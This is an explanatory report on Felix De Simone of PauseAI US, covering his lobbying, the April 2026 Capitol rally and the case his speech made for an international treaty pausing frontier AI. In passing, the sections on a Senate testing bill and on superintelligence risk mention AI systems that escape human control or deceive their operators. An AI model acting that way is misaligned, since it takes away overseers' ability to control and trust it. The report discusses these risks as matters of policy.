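# Felix De Simone and the protests of PauseAI US

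## Who Felix De Simone is and what his job at PauseAI US covers

Felix De Simone is the organizing director of PauseAI US, an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. He works in Washington, where he lobbies Congress and trains volunteers to do the same, and he recruits people to run the group's local branches. PauseAI US also holds protests outside government buildings and the offices of AI companies. De Simone spoke at one at the US Capitol in April 2026, but it is harder to establish how much he is involved in organizing the protests, and his title doesn't make this clear.

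### What the group wants to pause

Campaigners use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Superintelligence" is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. PauseAI US wants a treaty (a "pause treaty" from here on) that would stop work on frontier AI so that nobody builds superintelligence before people know how to control it.

The proposed pause would be based on computing power. Developers train a model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the amount of calculation roughly indicates how capable the model will be. In its profile on the volunteering site Idealist, PauseAI US asks governments to regulate those chips, pause training runs above a set threshold of computing power, and cooperate so that no company or country builds unsafe AI. Systems below the threshold could stay in use. The international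 side of the movement has a similar plan. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with means of verification and a standing body to enforce it. The pause would have no fixed length. PauseAI US wants it to last until developers know how to keep powerful systems safe, while PauseAI Global (2026) says in its charter that the pause should last until there are binding international safety standards, and that it is not asking for a permanent stop.

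Fear of human extinction motivates this work. PauseAI US argues that the industry is heading for systems nobody can control, with almost no guardrails, and cites surveys of thousands of AI researchers as evidence of a 1 in 6 chance that such systems would wipe out humanity. De Simone gives the same reason for his own involvement, but not everyone who turns up shares it. Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, has described the membership as a coalition that includes artists worried about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes. Extinction is her main fear, and she wrote under a fundraising appeal by PauseAI US (2024) that it is also the main fear of most of the leadership.

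### Two organizations with one name

The international organization, PauseAI, predates PauseAI US. Joep Meindertsma, who runs a Dutch software firm, put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI Global's *Legal information* lists its legal body as a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, which dates from 13 February 2024. The organization now goes by the name PauseAI Global and operates as a federation of local groups and national chapters. Maxime Fournes is now its chief executive, and Meindertsma chairs the board.

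Elmore set up PauseAI US separately. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had researched the welfare of wild animals. Goldman (2026) identified her as founder and executive director in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, an April 2026 report for Fortune. The American group has its own 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities, which may lobby only within limits. These limits are part of why the two groups are legally distinct. Elmore, who writes as PauseAI US on the funding site Manifund, told a donor there that an organization that lobbies in the United States has to follow American lobbying law closely.

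Elmore also described a difference in method. Around the end of 2024, PauseAI Global had no full-time employees and put volunteers in leadership positions, which she thought was poor planning. She preferred to hire staff and have them direct volunteers towards two set activities, protesting and grassroots lobbying. Grassroots lobbying means getting ordinary constituents, rather than paid lobbyists, to press their own legislators. Elmore was asking for money when she wrote this, and said she was biased.

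PauseAI US and PauseAI Global are easy to confuse. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore calls PauseAI US a separate legal entity that she runs, and Da Rui and Fournes also call it distinct, with a different leadership and approach. But PauseAI's *About Us* lists Elmore among the heads of national chapters, which makes PauseAI US look like a branch. PauseAI Global has since publicly broken with PauseAI US, in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Both organizations have an organizing director, De Simone at PauseAI US and Irina Tavera at PauseAI Global, so a press report that mentions "PauseAI's organizing director" may not mean De Simone.

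### From environmental campaigns to AI

De Simone came to AI from environmental organizing. According to a staff biography in PauseAI US's *Gov’t Action Kit* (2024), a plan to mail information packs to some 600 American officeholders, he led grassroots campaigns in Michigan, Massachusetts and California on causes ranging from ocean conservation to protecting pollinating insects. He organized groups of more than 40 volunteers, built coalitions of academics, community groups and local officials, and met with congressional offices. Elmore adds that De Simone was a leader of the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many people who worry about AI came to the issue through it.

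De Simone gave a more specific account of his lobbying in reply to a comment on the 2024 appeal. The commenter was confident in the group's protests but less sure of its lobbying, and asked why anyone should expect him to be good at it. De Simone replied that his environmental campaigns were mostly volunteer management, canvassing and coalition-building, but included some lobbying. In two statewide campaigns, he said, he met with about 60 state legislative offices in total and helped persuade Massachusetts to pass clean-energy legislation, against the fossil fuel industry, and California to pass pollinator protection, against pesticide makers. The staff biography makes a slightly weaker claim, that his advocacy "contributed to" the Massachusetts law and to California's restrictions on pesticides that kill bees.

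Neither version names the bills, and both come from De Simone or his employer. Large coalitions usually support laws like these, so it would be hard to say how much one organizer's meetings contributed. The number of meetings is more useful, because it means he had met with many legislators' staff before he raised AI with them. In her answer to the same commenter, Elmore acknowledged that De Simone was young and "hasn't had many years of experience at anything", but wrote that he had the relevant kinds of experience and the tact for the role.

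### The Washington job

De Simone was already organizing director in early September 2024, the date on the *Gov't Action Kit*. He had moved his work to Washington in August. In its appeal that November, PauseAI US listed three staff (Elmore, De Simone and Lee Green, the newly hired director of operations), put salaries at $260,000 a year and warned that its money would run out at the end of December. Donors then gave about $100,000 through Manifund.

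In the appeal, PauseAI US divided its programme into protesting and lobbying, and named De Simone only under lobbying. He was to lobby on Capitol Hill and connect constituents with their representatives. He also ran regular workshops on the chat platform Discord, where members of the public wrote emails and letters timed to particular events. One set of messages went to the California legislature during hearings on SB-1047, a bill to impose safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models. Another went to people attending an AI safety conference to express hope for a global treaty. He also attended activist events around a United Nations summit. On Manifund, Elmore called him the group's "dedicated lobbyist".

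By the time of his comment, a few months into the job, De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices, about 3 percent of the total. He chose offices from both parties, preferring members of the committees that handle science, technology and commerce and of the House's bipartisan task force on AI. Over the next six months, he planned to speak with more than 50 further offices and hold a series of briefings for congressional staff on extinction risk, a pause as the solution, and international coordination. He reported that many offices had never heard of the risk that people might lose control of AI. He saw this as an opportunity, because he thought whoever explained the problem first would strongly influence how the office thought about it. He considered his work on the treaty his particular contribution, since other safety groups in Washington mostly worked on domestic regulation.

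There is no record of whether he reached the 50. Later figures cover the whole organization. By May 2026, the PauseAI US page on the donation site Every.org listed 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. The programme relies on volunteers who meet their own representatives, so the 194 meetings should not all be credited to De Simone. The count also doesn't show what the meetings achieved. In 2024, before most of them took place, the *Gov't Action Kit* acknowledged that PauseAI "hasn't had all that much success with grassroots lobbying" and had yet to see a law or executive action in line with its proposal.

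For PauseCon DC, the group's conference of 11–14 April 2026, De Simone scheduled meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty people, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account by a participant who was impressed by the event. This was a larger effort than visiting 16 offices himself. Scheduling meetings for others is also closer to what his title suggests, and it depends on having constituents to send.

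### Local groups

Those constituents come largely from the local groups, and recruiting people to lead them is the other half of De Simone's job. In a notice online by April 2026, PauseAI US advertised for volunteers with some knowledge of AI governance to run a group for 5 to 10 hours a week, and listed De Simone's email address for questions. A group leader would hold public events on AI risk, engage with federal and state officials through lobbying campaigns and meetings in the district, build relationships with other activists and the local press, and coordinate with the national organization on policy campaigns. Students could apply for a more structured summer version. The notice does not mention protests, although a "public-facing event" could be one. On Idealist, the group has advertised for leaders in ten cities, including Seattle, Philadelphia, Detroit, Nashville and Miami.

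The target for 2026 was to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75. The participant who reported it called this "roughly doubling", but it is a 2.5-fold increase. PauseAI US has since reported over 50 groups in 25 states. If the starting figure was right, that is fast growth but still well short of the goal. The count is of groups PauseAI US has "founded", and volunteer groups often become inactive, so the number of active groups may be lower.

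The same page now divides the programme into media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying, whereas Elmore in 2024 divided it into protesting and lobbying. Protests come under media, as one of several ways of presenting the idea of a pause to the public. De Simone's known duties are in volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying. His latest title on record is still organizing director. He used it to introduce himself in his speech at the Capitol on 13 April 2026, which he published as *A future worth fighting for*.

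### Who had charge of protests

The closest thing to a written division of labour is a page from PauseAI's international website that lists the movement's volunteer teams and their leaders. The page exists in several undated drafts, which differ on who led the protest team.

PauseAI's team list has six teams in what appears to be its earliest draft, with no protest team and no role for De Simone. A much longer version, which existed by 5 October 2024, has William Baird in charge of protests. De Simone leads three teams in that version: lobbying, "organisers" (where people who run local groups report back and share what works) and oversight, which keeps track of all the other teams. In a version that existed by 20 November 2024, Baird still leads protests and De Simone also has the press team. Elmore appears as leader of the protest team in only one version, which also existed by 5 October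 2024. De Simone's teams in that version are oversight, lobbying, organisers and communications.

The dates give only the latest that each version could be, so they don't establish whether Baird or Elmore came first. The team descriptions on the Elmore list match those on a PauseAI draft without leaders' names, which has the highest number in the website's series of previews. This suggests that the Elmore list is the later one and that she took over from Baird sometime in 2024. The evidence is thin, because the Elmore list itself has a lower preview number than either Baird list. That doesn't rule out a later date, though, since developers can keep revising a draft long after it gets its number.

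The order of the versions hardly matters for De Simone, because every version that includes him lists him as leader of both the lobbying team and the organizers' team, and none has him leading protests. The protest team's job was to set dates, settle the message and supply local organizers with materials. His position on the oversight team gave him a supervisory link to the protest team, because the oversight team's leader was supposed to talk regularly with the other leaders and make sure their teams were functioning. He also worked with the local organizers the protest team was meant to supply. On paper at least, he was close to the protests in 2024 but not responsible for them.

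The lists are of the international movement's volunteer teams, from a period when the American staff still held posts in the movement. They are evidence of what De Simone was supposed to do, but they can't show who picked the site of a given protest, got the permit or brought the signs. In a group with three employees and many volunteers, almost anyone could have done those things. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, Anthony Fleming organized the Capitol protest in April 2026. He runs the Washington local group, and his name is on none of the lists.

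## The demonstration at the US Capitol on 13 April 2026

The protest Fleming organized took place on a Monday afternoon in front of the Capitol, during PauseCon DC. In its public notice, PauseAI called supporters to the West Front Lawn from 4 to 6 p.m. for a "US Capitol Day of Action". It said the demonstration would have a permit from the US Capitol Police and would be a "peaceful, lawful, and respectful call for Congress to protect their constituents". Fleming's local group, PauseAI DC, used the same text on its sign-up page, *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action*.

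PauseAI demanded in its notice for the rally that the United States "lead the way on regulations to ban unsafe superhuman AI". It cited as precedents the reduction of nuclear arsenals, the restrictions on chemical and biological weapons, the rejection of human cloning and the rescue of the ozone layer. Most of these involved agreements between countries, but the notice doesn't contain the word "treaty". This is odd, because a treaty is the group's main demand, and De Simone later wrote that the volunteers who met with Congress that week were there to support one. Someone who read only the notice could have thought the rally was calling for domestic law.

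### From sign-making to Capitol Hill

De Simone posted the invitation to PauseCon on 16 February 2026, four days before the first application deadline. In it, PauseAI US called the event its first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying and promised to finish with "our largest demonstration ever". Saturday was for arrivals and a group dinner, and Sunday for a full day of training. On Monday, participants would meet with the offices of their own representative and senators and then go to the protest. Tuesday was a spillover day for more meetings.

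The fullest account of those days is by an attendee from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that also wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The attendee, who went in a personal capacity, thought the conference was "really, really good". They had expected to disagree with PauseAI US more, because they had mostly seen arguments about it online.

The conference began with an informal sign-making session and talks by local organizers, some from as far away as Boise and Anchorage. One had canvassed people queuing for a music festival, and others immediately planned to do the same. Another had kept contacting his representative's office for weeks until it changed its position.

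In the lobbying workshop, PauseAI US told volunteers to ask for a global treaty, be frank about their fears, stay nonviolent and follow the law scrupulously. Several slides explained the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public and politicians consider acceptable to discuss. The plan was to shift it until a treaty was a mainstream position. The attendee noticed some tension between this workshop, which focused on polite conversations with policymakers, and a talk in which Elmore called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy".

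Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence, came as a guest speaker and advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty is a specific instrument that the Senate has to ratify. The attendee later told De Simone that this was good advice for a think-tank expert but unnecessary for a worried constituent, and that "treaty" was short enough to fit on a sign.

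### What the volunteers asked Congress for

PauseAI US told volunteers to open every meeting by asking the legislator to speak publicly about the risk of extinction and to support an international treaty, in particular one between the United States and China, to halt frontier AI development. As a more moderate option, volunteers could ask the legislator to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

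Some requests depended on the legislator's committees. Volunteers were to ask members of the foreign affairs committees and the committee on China for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for a hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They were also to ask senators on the Commerce Committee to push for a floor vote on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

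Volunteers also had answers ready for the objection that China would carry on regardless. They were to reply that China does not want to lose control of AI either and has said so, that bitter enemies made agreements during the Cold War, and that inspectors could verify a halt because advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain with few producers. The third point matters most for the proposal, because a shared interest in avoiding disaster doesn't help much if each side suspects the other of cheating. A treaty therefore depends on whether governments can track the chips.

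As introduced on 29 September 2025, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require testing of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations), but would not pause AI development. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

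Department testers would try to break the systems' safeguards as a skilled attacker would, and would collect data on how likely each system was to escape human control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons. But the bill does not set a standard that a system has to meet, so a developer that took part and supplied the requested material could release a system even after an alarming report. The ban covers only release outside the company, so a developer could keep training a system and using it internally.

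The bill's planning requirements are closer to PauseAI's concerns. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Governments would need similar monitoring to enforce a pause treaty. The department would also have to draw up options, "including potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

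The two senators presented the bill in much milder terms. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, they talked about national security, civil liberties, infrastructure and jobs, and neither mentioned extinction. At the conference, some people described the bill to the attendee as a "messaging bill", meaning one that mainly makes a point, while others thought it was solid transparency regulation. The attendee had mixed feelings about the bill, which PauseAI US had officially endorsed, but raised it in one meeting.

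The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction and had taken no further action by June 2026, when the bill had two cosponsors, according to the bill tracker Legisletter (*S. 2938*). A bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is much closer to the rally's slogan. It would ban artificial superintelligence outright and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). There is no evidence that the rally or the meetings influenced this bill.

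It is also hard to tell how the meetings went. Over two days, the attendee met with staff in four offices and got only a follow-up contact from a fifth. The staffers asked good questions, but the attendee noted that their job includes being friendly and making visitors feel heard. All five offices belonged to Democrats, who had little influence over Republican-controlled committees.

### Who did what

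The attendee credited Fleming and a volunteer called TJ for the protest, who arranged to haul hundreds of pounds of signs and supplies to the lawn and back. The attendee thanked De Simone for scheduling the congressional meetings, but felt some regret at missing the chance to practice arranging them. De Simone had also prepared the binders for the meetings.

De Simone did some of the lobbying himself. On Tuesday he was standing in for a constituent who couldn't make a meeting at the office of Representative Veronica Escobar of El Paso, and the attendee offered to come along. They agreed that the attendee would explain the dangers of AI and De Simone would cover policy. Escobar had planned to meet them, but because of a vote she only had time to say hello. The attendee thought it might still have been the best meeting of the trip.

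Fleming and De Simone seem to have divided the work similarly for an earlier and much smaller event. Fleming hosted a march from the Capitol to the State Department to demand that the department start negotiating an AI treaty. On the undated sign-up page, PauseAI DC's *DC March for an AI Treaty*, De Simone's name appears only above the words "invites you to join". This probably means he shared the link, since the page for the April rally has a different person's name in the same place.

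De Simone still played a substantial part in the April rally. He spoke at it, and he publicized and helped run the conference that brought volunteers to Washington that day. The local group would probably have struggled to gather a comparable crowd by itself, since the page for the earlier march lists only seven attendees.

### How many people came

De Simone put the turnout at "close to 100 participants". This is the only turnout figure, and he works for the group that held the rally. The attendee called the crowd "large and visible" but gave no number. On 25 March, almost three weeks before the event, PauseAI DC's sign-up page listed 53 people as going, which is compatible with De Simone's figure but doesn't confirm it. De Simone did not repeat the promise that this would be the group's largest demonstration.

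Nobody published a breakdown of how many of the 100 people at the rally came from outside the conference, so the number can only be inferred. De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 people. If all of them went on to the rally, there were at most about 40 others, including PauseAI US staff, members of Fleming's local group and conference-goers who had no meetings, such as the few visitors from abroad. In that case, probably well under 40 people, and perhaps only a handful, had no earlier connection to PauseAI.

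This estimate could be too low. Some of the sixty may have skipped the rally or still been in meetings when it started at 4 p.m., and each absence would allow for one more outsider in the crowd. But organizers tend to overestimate turnout, and if only 80 people came, including all sixty, then only 20 were outsiders. Either way, most people at the rally probably already supported a pause. De Simone wrote that the conference drew "dozens" of advocates from 18 states, so the crowd at least came from far beyond Washington.

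### Reception and press coverage

The attendee, who had never been to a protest before, found this one well organized and felt encouraged to go to more. There were a lot of speeches, and the attendee thought some were quite good but didn't agree with all of them. Some passers-by stopped to talk, but the rally attracted little attention otherwise. The attendee thought this was because Washington sees so many protests that people there have become largely immune to them.

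The attendee was sympathetic to the protest and had no obvious reason to play down the public's interest, so this part of the account is fairly credible. The attendee also thought the rally had succeeded anyway, perhaps mostly by helping participants see themselves as people who stand up together and press Congress to act. That is plausible for volunteers who usually work in small groups scattered across the country, but it is one newcomer's impression from the week of the event. A better test would be how many of the participants were still active months later.

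On Friday 10 April, the day before the conference began, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had been a member of PauseAI's public Discord server, and the press took an interest in PauseAI because of this connection. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI told Fortune that none contained an explicit call to violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act".

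Goldman's article for Fortune, published on 15 April, two days after the rally, covered the attack and the groups facing questions because of it. It mentions the rally in the caption to a photograph of Elmore supplied by PauseAI US and in Elmore's account of her week. Elmore told Goldman that she had been travelling to Washington to prepare for the demonstration and the meetings, and landed to questions about the attack. She described the Washington events as "democratic change through democratic means" and said critics were smearing her group by linking it to the suspect. She said the Discord server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organize.

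Goldman also spoke to two outside observers, who disagreed about how much responsibility such groups bear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence but argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could itself contribute to extremism. One suspect's messages are not enough evidence to show whether warnings about extinction make violence more likely.

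In March, before the attack, the sign-up page already promised a "peaceful, lawful, and respectful" rally. Elmore also told Goldman that she had earlier thrown out the two founders of Stop AI, a group that targets OpenAI with direct action, because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience.

Goldman did not report the rally's turnout or mention the demand for a treaty. She quoted Elmore at length but did not name De Simone, and no other outlet is known to have quoted him about the rally.

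## What De Simone argued at the Capitol, and his case for protest

The only source for what De Simone said at the rally is the text he published. He began with spaceflight and ended by demanding a treaty. Some of his arguments in between are more convincing than others, and events since April have strengthened a few of them.

### The rocket with a 20 percent chance of exploding

De Simone introduced himself as a "giant space nerd" who would otherwise be in the mountains with his telescope. He praised NASA for inspecting every part of a rocket and planning every manoeuvre, which it can do because its engineers understand how spacecraft work. He asked the crowd to imagine NASA launching people on rockets that it couldn't steer and that had a 20 percent chance of blowing up. He said AI companies were doing exactly this, with the whole Earth as their testing ground.

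Some well-known people have given figures that high. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent.

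De Simone also said that industry executives "routinely admit" to a double-digit chance that their product could destroy humanity. Musk fits that description. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits it less well. When an interviewer asked for his probability of doom, he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) also reported that Sundar Pichai of Google has called the risk "actually pretty high" without giving a number. Judging by these statements, "routinely" is an exaggeration.

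De Simone added that the executives were, if anything, the optimists, but surveys of researchers suggest the opposite. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes one in which half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The typical answer was therefore around 5 percent, well below Musk's or Amodei's. "The inventors of modern AI" also don't all agree with De Simone that humanity is racing off a cliff. Hinton is very worried, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

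It is also unclear how reliable these numbers are. Engineers can estimate a rocket's failure rate from component tests and past launches, but there are no past superintelligences to study. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the survey because he thought many of its questions took the perspective of people who already expected doom. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team asked over 4,000 researchers the more open question of what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent raised existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). But a researcher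 who believed there was a 5 percent chance of extinction could still have named misinformation as their biggest worry.

De Simone's analogy would still work with a figure lower than 20 percent, since few people would board a rocket or a plane with a 5 percent chance of exploding. A sceptic would have to argue that the true figure is tiny, and the lack of data makes that as hard to establish as 20 percent. His contrast with NASA is useful here, because NASA can explain why it expects a rocket to work, and AI companies can't yet do the same for superintelligence.

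### Who agreed to the risk

De Simone then asked what right the companies had to play a "species-wide game of Russian Roulette". He said no other field in science, engineering or medicine would tolerate this kind of risk. That is not quite true, since patients choose dangerous operations and NASA lost two of its 135 space shuttle flights. But those patients and astronauts had agreed to the risk. His argument is stronger if he means that other fields don't let a company impose a risk like this on bystanders.

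Five months later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", almost the same words De Simone had used. Coxon also wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His account offers some support for De Simone's claim that things are "even worse on the inside than we know", although it comes from only one person.

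Polls give a rough idea of what the bystanders think. In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A majority of the national security experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of global AI leadership. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured "slowing or stopping", an answer that combines two different policies. De Simone can fairly say that the public hasn't agreed to the current pace, but it is less clear that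 most people would support a halt.

### A race with no winners

According to De Simone, the companies' excuse is that if they don't build the doomsday device, their enemies will. He replied that this is "a race with no winners", because the outcome is the same whoever builds superintelligence first. He had made the same case to congressional offices in 2024, urging them to think of the technology as a "doomsday device" rather than a "weapon" that its first builder would control.

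This assumes that nobody could control superintelligence. If one country could, it would matter a great deal who built it first. De Simone didn't argue for the assumption in his speech, but people inside the companies have since said things close to it. Hubinger said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Both statements are about the present, and De Simone's claim would no longer hold if researchers later solved the problem.

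Even if he is right about control, it doesn't follow that a government should stop. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) modelled the choice as a game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design ever better successors. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage *r*, which both players suffer equally. If both start, the damage is 2*r*.

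In this version, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, compared with 0 if neither does. The result depends on *r*:

| Expected damage | Each player's best choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Start | Both do better than if neither had started |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Start | Both do worse than if neither had started (a Prisoner's Dilemma) |
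| Above 1 | Hold back | Nobody starts |

Conitzer also considered a case in which a second builder adds no further damage. This is closer to De Simone's doomsday device, since one is enough to kill everyone. A player whose rival is already building suffers *r* either way, so it does better to build too and collect the benefit. But if *r* is above 1 and the rival holds back, building leaves the player worse off. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If your neighbour is going to light candles regardless, you lose nothing by lighting yours.

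So even if superintelligence is a doomsday device, "they'll build it anyway" is still a coherent, if bleak, reason for companies to build it. But a treaty would be easier to keep than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a country that expects its rival to hold back would gain nothing by cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would gain by cheating, so a treaty would need much stronger enforcement. The prospects for a treaty therefore depend heavily on how dangerous both governments think the technology is. De Simone seems to have understood this in practice, since he wrote that he spent a lot of his time with congressional offices on loss-of-control scenarios.

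### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

De Simone called inevitability "a coward's retort". A few months earlier, Amodei had written that humanity was entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). De Simone argued that the AI lobby would not spend millions of dollars to crush regulation if superhuman AI were coming anyway. This inference is weak, because a company would fight rules that cost it money even if it was certain that somebody would eventually build superintelligence. The lobbying does suggest that companies expect regulation to affect them. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

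Better evidence came from the industry in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They are unlikely to have asked if they thought nobody could slow it. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, takes a position between Amodei's and De Simone's. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. That view is compatible with a pause that lasts until developers know how to make such systems safe.

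### The nuclear precedents

De Simone's main evidence that rivals can cooperate came from the Cold War. He said the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban aboveground nuclear tests after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the two countries banned intermediate-range missiles after Carl Sagan and his colleagues warned of nuclear winter.

The 1963 treaty, which Britain also signed, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It is still in force. It had no inspectors, because each side could detect the other's tests from a distance with its own instruments. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, so they left those tests out. Both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

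The 1987 treaty went much further, eliminating all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile plants. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation. China had never joined the treaty and was free to build such missiles throughout.

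De Simone implied that fear of catastrophe produced both agreements. This is plausible for the test ban, which the governments signed less than a year after the crisis, although they had been negotiating since 1958. It is less convincing for the missile treaty, because talks on those missiles began in 1981, two years before Sagan and his colleagues published their warning.

The precedents show that bitter enemies can make arms agreements and, in the second case, let inspectors in. This is harder with AI. Governments owned the missiles, and giving them up cost the civilian economy very little, whereas private companies build frontier AI and expect to profit from it. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the problem as a mixture of nuclear and environmental policy, with a risk of extinction on one side and lost economic benefits on the other. Finke also notes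 that governments accepted nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. Few governments seem to see AI as that dangerous yet. One expert thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

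De Simone had a better precedent in the nuclear non-proliferation agreements he described to congressional offices in 2024, which combine limits on weapons with inspections of a civilian industry. In its *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says it modelled the central article of its draft AI treaty on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even that treaty has had failures, most famously North Korea's withdrawal.

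### China, verification and the cost of delay

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the most common objection in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China's reaction to American companies' calls for a slowdown gives him some support. China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But it might respond differently if the US government offered equal limits.

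De Simone's answer to cheating is verification. In his 2024 comments he listed three methods: tracking chips, detecting large training runs, and mechanisms that let chips report on their own use. He didn't explain them in detail, but in outline, governments would keep a register of advanced chips and check where they were. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs many of these chips and a lot of electricity. Reporting built into the chips could reveal a run that inspectors had missed.

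Supporters of a treaty acknowledge that this is difficult. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work at MIRI, said it would be hard to distinguish harmless from dangerous AI activity. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. The second limit is one-hundredth of the testing threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety but requires inspectors to watch many more computers.

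According to Finke, a deeper problem is that a cap on computing power would not by itself pause AI. Developers would keep finding better algorithms and training data, so they could build more capable systems under the same cap. Governments would have to keep lowering it or restrict research as well. Countries outside the treaty could also catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Few of De Simone's methods are ready, though governments could develop them. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace.

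Delay would also have drawbacks. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarizes opponents' argument that premature rules would forfeit AI's benefits and give up strategic ground to China. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would harm safety research by pushing it back towards theory. According to the essay, earlier researchers worked mainly from theory and did very little to make powerful AI safer.

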